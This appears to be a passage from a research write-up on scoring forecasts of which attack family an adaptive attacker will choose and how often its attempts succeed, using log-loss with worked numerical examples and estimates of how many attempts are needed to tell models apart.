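Log-loss, the average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened), can score all these forecasts. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. Suppose that after the fix to A described earlier, a level-2 attacker uses C 70% of the time and A and B 15% each. A correct typed forecast has an expected log-loss of 0.82. A forecast that the attacker will keep its old mix, with B at 70% and the others at 15% each, has an expected log-loss of 1.67, which is worse than the 1.10 from giving all three families equal probability. If the attacker instead keeps its old mix, the typed forecast scores 1.67 and the old-mix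 forecast scores 0.82.

Predicting whether an attempt succeeds is a weaker test because each attempt has only two outcomes. Suppose the true success rate is 22%, which the typed model predicts correctly, while the capability baseline predicts 35.5%. The difference in log-loss is only about 0.04 per attempt and would take around 170 independent attempts to reach two standard errors. The difference in the family forecasts above would reach two standard errors in fewer than ten. In both cases, the evaluator would need to repeat the comparison across training runs and defenders, since each attacker counts as one subject.

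A type model could also predict family choice well but predict success no better than the capability gap does. It would then help developers decide which attacks to prepare for, but it would not improve their estimate of how often attackers will succeed.
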